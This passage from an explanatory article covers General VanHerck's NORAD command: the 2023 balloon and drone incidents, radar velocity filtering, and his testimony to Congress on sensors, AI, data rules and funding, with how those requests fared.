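VanHerck said that he had not shot the balloon down near Alaska because it posed no physical military threat and had shown no hostile intent, so he did not have the authority to act immediately. President Joe Biden later wanted it brought down, but military advisers recommended waiting until the debris would fall into the sea. In the meantime, bases along the route could protect sensitive activities from the balloon's sensors, and American aircraft could study it. The week of tracking illustrates what VanHerck meant by decision space, because it gave the government choices that it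 would not have had with ten minutes' notice.

VanHerck told reporters on 6 February that other balloons had flown near or over North America in previous years and that NORAD had not detected them. He called this "a domain awareness gap". Intelligence agencies had identified the flights afterwards from other sources.

As with the gyrocopter, someone in the government had useful data that the people on watch did not. US officials also told reporters that intelligence agencies had tracked the January balloon since its launch from Hainan, an island in southern China. At least part of the failure with the large balloons was in processing and sharing information.

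NORAD's radar filters were another part of the problem. Many radars measure speed from the Doppler effect, the change in frequency when a wave bounces off a moving object. The change is

2 × speed toward or away from the radar × radar frequency ÷ speed of light.

For a radar operating at 1.3 gigahertz, an airliner approaching at 250 meters per second shifts the signal by about 2,170 hertz. A balloon drifting toward the radar at 15 meters per second shifts it by about 130 hertz, as a flying goose would. If the balloon drifts across the beam, the shift is close to zero. Operators can screen out geese by ignoring everything below a certain speed, but this also screens out slow balloons.

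VanHerck explained on 12 February that NORAD had used such "velocity gates" and had adjusted some of them to detect smaller, slower objects. This required no new sensor. Operators were also looking harder, which probably helped them find more objects.

American fighters shot down an object off northern Alaska on 10 February, another over Canada's Yukon on the 11th and a third over Lake Huron on the 12th. Officials said that the objects might endanger airliners because they were flying at about 20,000 to 40,000 feet. Pilots who flew past the objects could not identify them. On 16 February Biden said that all three were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. An Illinois hobby club had lost contact with one of its small balloons off Alaska that week, and the forecast winds would have carried it over the Yukon on the 11th.

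Those three days are the closest thing to a public test of what VanHerck proposed. NORAD made its existing radars more sensitive, found objects it would previously have missed, and sent fighters to destroy three that were probably harmless. Three cases in a tense week are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, but they show that human review may not be enough to prevent a mistake when the people involved cannot identify what the sensors have found.

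Machine learning might have helped separate balloons from powered aircraft. A balloon moves with the wind, so software could compare every slow track with the weather forecast. It could check far more tracks than a human operator could follow, without discarding everything slow. It would have more trouble telling a Chinese balloon from an American one.

### The drones over Langley

In December 2023, near the end of VanHerck's command, unidentified drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia on many nights during a period of about two and a half weeks. Langley is home to F-22s, the type of fighter that had shot down the Chinese balloon. In a 2025 television interview, after retiring, VanHerck said he had sent fighters, airborne radar aircraft and helicopters to help identify the drones. The government has not publicly identified who flew them.

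People at the base could see the drones, and commanders had more than two weeks to act, but they did not stop the flights. NORAD's long-range radars are designed to detect aircraft at higher altitudes and are poorly suited to tracking small drones near the ground. Adjusting filters or combining old data can do little when the radars barely detect the target. Commanders also faced legal limits on shooting down drones over the United States, and bullets or debris could have hit people below.

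## What he asked Congress for and how lawmakers responded

At a House Armed Services Committee hearing on 14 April 2021, more than two years before drones appeared over Langley, Representative Austin Scott asked VanHerck whether he had the authority to protect bases from small unmanned aircraft. VanHerck replied that commanders could protect people and equipment on federal installations. He wanted to be able to act while the drones were farther away, and was working with the Federal Aviation Administration on the rules.

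For AI, too, he mainly asked for rule changes. Most of the money he wanted was for sensors, and he did not name a sum for AI at his two posture hearings in 2021.

### Money for sensors

At the April hearing, Representative Salud Carbajal asked VanHerck for his top three budget priorities apart from the Next Generation Interceptor, a planned missile to shoot down a limited number of warheads from a country such as North Korea. VanHerck put over-the-horizon radar first and undersea surveillance second. His third priority was information that would let leaders act before an attack. For that, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NORTHCOM's Budget Priority*, he wanted to use machine learning to combine data from the new sensors with existing intelligence and public sources such as social media.

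A month earlier, Senator Mark Kelly had given VanHerck a chance to ask for AI money. Kelly, who chaired the subcommittee on emerging threats, asked him about AI and then about research gaps that deserved more investment. VanHerck replied, "Not specific to research," and said the country should put sensors in space sooner, according to the hearing transcript, *United States Southern Command and United States Northern Command* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2021).

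That answer fits his view that the AI he needed already existed. But someone still has to pay to adapt the software, connect it to military networks and maintain it. In April, he told Representative Marilyn Strickland that Canada had just provided additional funding for Pathfinder, his prototype for combining air sensor data.

Admiral Faller of Southern Command described the problem more directly, telling Senator Gary Peters that efforts such as a pilot program to analyze criminals' use of cryptocurrency depended every year on extra support from Congress or on his "unfunded request". In these requests, also called unfunded priorities lists, commanders tell Congress what they want that is not in the president's budget. Relying on them is a poor way to pay for software because a useful program may have no money the following year.

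In his written testimony, VanHerck also asked Congress to pass budgets on time. When Congress has not passed a budget by the start of the fiscal year on 1 October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which funds the government at roughly the previous year's rate but generally bars new programs. A late budget therefore does more harm to a commander waiting for a new radar than to one using old equipment.

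### Retiring old systems to pay for new ones

Mike Rogers, the senior Republican on the House committee, complained in April 2021 that the planned $715 billion defense budget would not keep up with inflation. VanHerck told him that the commands would be fine in the near term but might fall behind their rivals if this continued. He added that the military would have to look for savings and might need to retire older equipment early, but he did not say which equipment.

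Lawmakers find this easier to support in general than when the equipment is based in their home states. At the March Senate hearing, Kevin Cramer questioned Air Force plans to retire RQ-4 surveillance drones and cut production of MQ-9s. Crews in his state, North Dakota, flew both. He accepted that the Air Force wanted to save money for new systems, but he asked Faller whether Southern Command could use the drones. Faller said his region was a good place for unmanned aircraft.

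Cramer then turned to VanHerck and praised an over-the-horizon radar study that had included tests at Camp Grafton, also in North Dakota. Each of his two positions was reasonable, since Southern Command was short of surveillance aircraft and NORAD needed to see farther north, but together they show why it is hard to pay for new sensors by retiring old ones.

### Rules for data, software and staff

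VanHerck made his most far-reaching request when Senator Marsha Blackburn asked how the Pentagon could make better use of AI and of the data behind Pathfinder. He said the Pentagon had led innovation 30 years earlier but industry was now ahead, especially in data, so the department should rethink how it bought technology. He added that using data differently might also require policy changes and "may even require some looks at law." He did not want to build a system and then discover that the rules prevented people from using it. Blackburn said she might come back to him for specifics.

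In April, Representative Doug Lamborn asked which authorities Congress should consider in that year's National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy. VanHerck named intelligence sharing, because American policies or laws sometimes kept officials from revealing information that might deter a rival. He did not identify a law that Congress should change.

Part of the problem may have been solvable without Congress. In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine, the Biden administration used its existing powers to declassify intelligence about Moscow's plans and make it public.

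The choice is harder when the data concerns private citizens. VanHerck told Lamborn that analysts could combine a count of the cars at a submarine base with social media posts or cell phone data. Few Americans would object if the base were Russian, but VanHerck was responsible for defending the United States itself, and commercial phone data can reveal where Americans live and whom they visit. Federal rules limit what military intelligence units may collect and keep about Americans.

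Some of the rules that slow data sharing are bureaucratic habits, and others exist to protect people. Lawmakers needed to know which kind VanHerck wanted to change. Faller touched on the difference when he told Representative Stephanie Murphy that rivals steal data, while Americans, "as a nation of laws", rightly have to buy and protect it. No one followed up with a question about privacy.

VanHerck argued for settling policy early, telling Representative Rick Larsen that the military could not "field capabilities and then wait till the end" to work out the policies and laws for AI. This was good advice, though he was thinking mainly of rules that would let commanders use the technology.

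In his written statements, VanHerck also asked for changes to how the Pentagon buys software and hires people. The usual purchasing process works better for a ship, which the Navy can specify years in advance, than for a program that developers should update every few weeks. Slow hiring can lose candidates, since a data scientist may take a job at a company while a government application is still under review. He also wanted the Pentagon to empower the CDAO, its data and AI office. Without enough authority, such an office can recommend common standards but cannot make the armed services adopt them.

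### The Senate hearing of March 2021

All 24 senators present on 16 March 2021 asked questions in five-minute rounds, and the hearing lasted nearly two and a half hours. The southern border took up much of the hearing. James Inhofe, the committee's senior Republican, put a photograph of migrants in Biden T-shirts into the record, and Tommy Tuberville asked VanHerck whether the country needed a wall. VanHerck declined to discuss the politics of a wall. Other senators asked about Covid-19, Chinese influence in Latin America, icebreakers and missile defense.

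Some lawmakers pressed VanHerck hard. Elizabeth Warren wanted a commitment to support vaccination in communities of color. When VanHerck said he was "agnostic" about where his teams went, she told him this was not good enough, and he apologized and said he was fully committed. Dan Sullivan asked several times whether it would be a mistake to delay or cut the new interceptor. VanHerck tried to stay out of the policy decision but eventually said cutting it would weaken the country's defenses.

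Questions about AI were much gentler. Deb Fischer asked him to explain domain awareness and then asked for more examples of the technology he was using, and he described Pathfinder and the gyrocopter. Peters asked him to explain why the information dominance experiments were "absolutely critical"; the next round began two days later. Kelly asked whether AI could help with the growing volume of sensor data and whether rivals were using it too. VanHerck said they were, "especially China".

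Blackburn came closest to expressing doubt when she asked whether the Pentagon was agile enough to act on the data. VanHerck said that it had adapted successfully in the past, though not always quickly, and that its culture had to change.

No senator asked how often the software was wrong, how the commands tested it or what safeguards they had. This is understandable, because each senator had five minutes and VanHerck presented AI as a way to help analysts, which sounds less dangerous than a weapon that chooses its own targets. The programs were also very small compared with a new fleet of interceptors.

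Cramer asked whether radar coverage to the north was modern enough to track any threat reliably. VanHerck said he remained concerned about the old North Warning System. He said Pathfinder's software would improve it, but the country also needed more modern equipment.

### The House hearings and the balloon

House members were also supportive in April 2021, but two of them asked questions that could have drawn out more detail. Strickland asked how Pathfinder was going and whether there were "any difficulties". VanHerck said that it was "going great" and that staff had previously relied on 12 manual systems, including phone calls, which could take minutes, whereas Pathfinder produced a picture in seconds. He did not mention any difficulties, and Strickland moved on to hypersonic weapons.

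Larsen asked what the military would do with so much information: "You get all that data; then what?" He compared VanHerck to a dog that had caught the car. Larsen said someone had to write algorithms to pick through the data, and suggested that the subcommittee on cyber and innovative technologies look at the subject. VanHerck said the results should go to everyone from the person "pulling a trigger" to the president, though he was more interested in the senior commanders and political leaders who could prevent a fight.

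That answer warranted a follow-up question, because software accurate enough to prompt a message to Moscow may not be accurate enough to rely on when firing a weapon. James Langevin later asked how VanHerck would incorporate AI into homeland defense, and VanHerck replied that planners should include it in every strategy and plan. As in the Senate, no one asked aloud about errors or safeguards.

Jim Cooper, who chaired the House Armed Services subcommittee on strategic forces, was less patient in March 2022. In his opening statement, he complained that the witnesses' written testimony was full of "new concepts, test beds, labs, initial operating capability, and other jargon". Russia had invaded Ukraine less than a week earlier, and he wanted weapons and systems that worked. He also wanted the Pentagon to be years ahead of industry, though VanHerck had told Blackburn a year earlier that it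 was behind.

Cooper was speaking to four witnesses and did not single out AI, but his complaint applied to VanHerck's case, which relied heavily on a prototype and a series of experiments. VanHerck repeated his general case for AI in his opening statement and gave no new results, according to a U.S. Space Command transcript, *House Armed Services Subcommittee on Strategic Forces Holds Hearing*.

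The Chinese balloon gave Congress a reason to care about detection. On 9 February 2023 the House voted 419 to 0 to condemn China for the flight. At a Senate appropriations hearing the same day, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska angrily asked Pentagon officials why the military had let the balloon cross her state. She was objecting to what commanders did after they found the balloon, and better software would not have settled whether to shoot it down over Alaska.

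### What happened to the money requests

VanHerck told Larsen in April 2021 that he hoped the fiscal 2022 budget would include over-the-horizon radar and undersea sensors. He instead put the radar on his unfunded priorities list for that year, and Congress funded it in fiscal 2023.

His testimony may have helped, but others also wanted the radar. The Air Force was already studying how to watch the northern approaches when he first appeared before the Senate as commander, and he told the House that President Biden and Canada's prime minister had discussed modernizing NORAD. The Air Force had also built over-the-horizon radars before, in Maine and Oregon late in the Cold War, but shut them down when the Soviet threat faded.

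Even with funding, the Air Force could not get a working radar quickly, because it had to find land and complete environmental reviews before building. The transmitter and receiver need large sites far enough apart that the outgoing signal does not drown out the faint returning one. The Air Force planned its first new pair of sites in Oregon and Idaho.

Canada made a larger public commitment. In June 2022 it announced a plan to spend C$38.6 billion over 20 years on NORAD modernization, including two over-the-horizon radar systems to look toward and beyond the Arctic. In March 2025 Prime Minister Mark Carney said Canada would work with Australia, which has operated such radars for decades, on a system costing more than C$6 billion. Canada expects the first part to start operating toward the end of the decade, more than eight years after VanHerck told Carbajal that this kind of radar was his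 top priority.

Work on space-based sensors moved faster. In February 2024, nine days after VanHerck left his command, the United States launched two prototype satellites designed to track hypersonic weapons closely enough to guide an interceptor. A budget law that President Trump signed in July 2025 provided about $24 billion for missile defense, including $7.2 billion for space-based sensors. By then Trump had ordered a much wider missile shield, later named Golden Dome, so the spending reflected his priorities as well as the military's longstanding requests.

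Spending on AI also grew, though not through VanHerck's commands. The Pentagon requested about $874 million for AI across the department in fiscal 2022 and $1.8 billion in fiscal 2024. Those totals covered uses from maintenance to intelligence analysis, and they do not show how much would have improved warning of an attack on North America.

He asked Congress to pass budgets on time, but every full-year defense appropriation for fiscal years 2021 through 2024 was late. The fiscal 2023 law, which contained the radar money, came nearly three months into the fiscal year. The laws for 2022 and 2024 were each more than five months late.

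### What happened to the rules

The Pentagon made more progress on buying software. In 2020, before VanHerck's first posture hearing, it created a faster purchasing process that let developers release software in stages and improve it as people used it. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed services to use this process by default. But under Hegseth, the Pentagon also froze most civilian hiring early that year and set out to cut its civilian workforce by 5 to 8 percent.

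The CDAO's position is harder to judge. When the office opened in 2022, its head reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking official. In August 2025 the department placed it under the official in charge of research and engineering. The renamed office has since spread its Maven software widely, but it still cannot use that software's reach to make the intelligence agencies release their data. In 2025 GAO found that classification rules still blocked sharing, which suggests that this part of VanHerck's request remained largely unmet.

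VanHerck's successor, General Guillot, continued to argue for earlier detection and better radar and undersea sensors. He also spent more time on small drones. In February 2025 he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that there had been about 350 drone detections over roughly 100 military installations in the previous year, and he asked for broader authority to stop them. Congress expanded that authority in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, more than four years after Scott had asked VanHerck whether he had the powers he needed.
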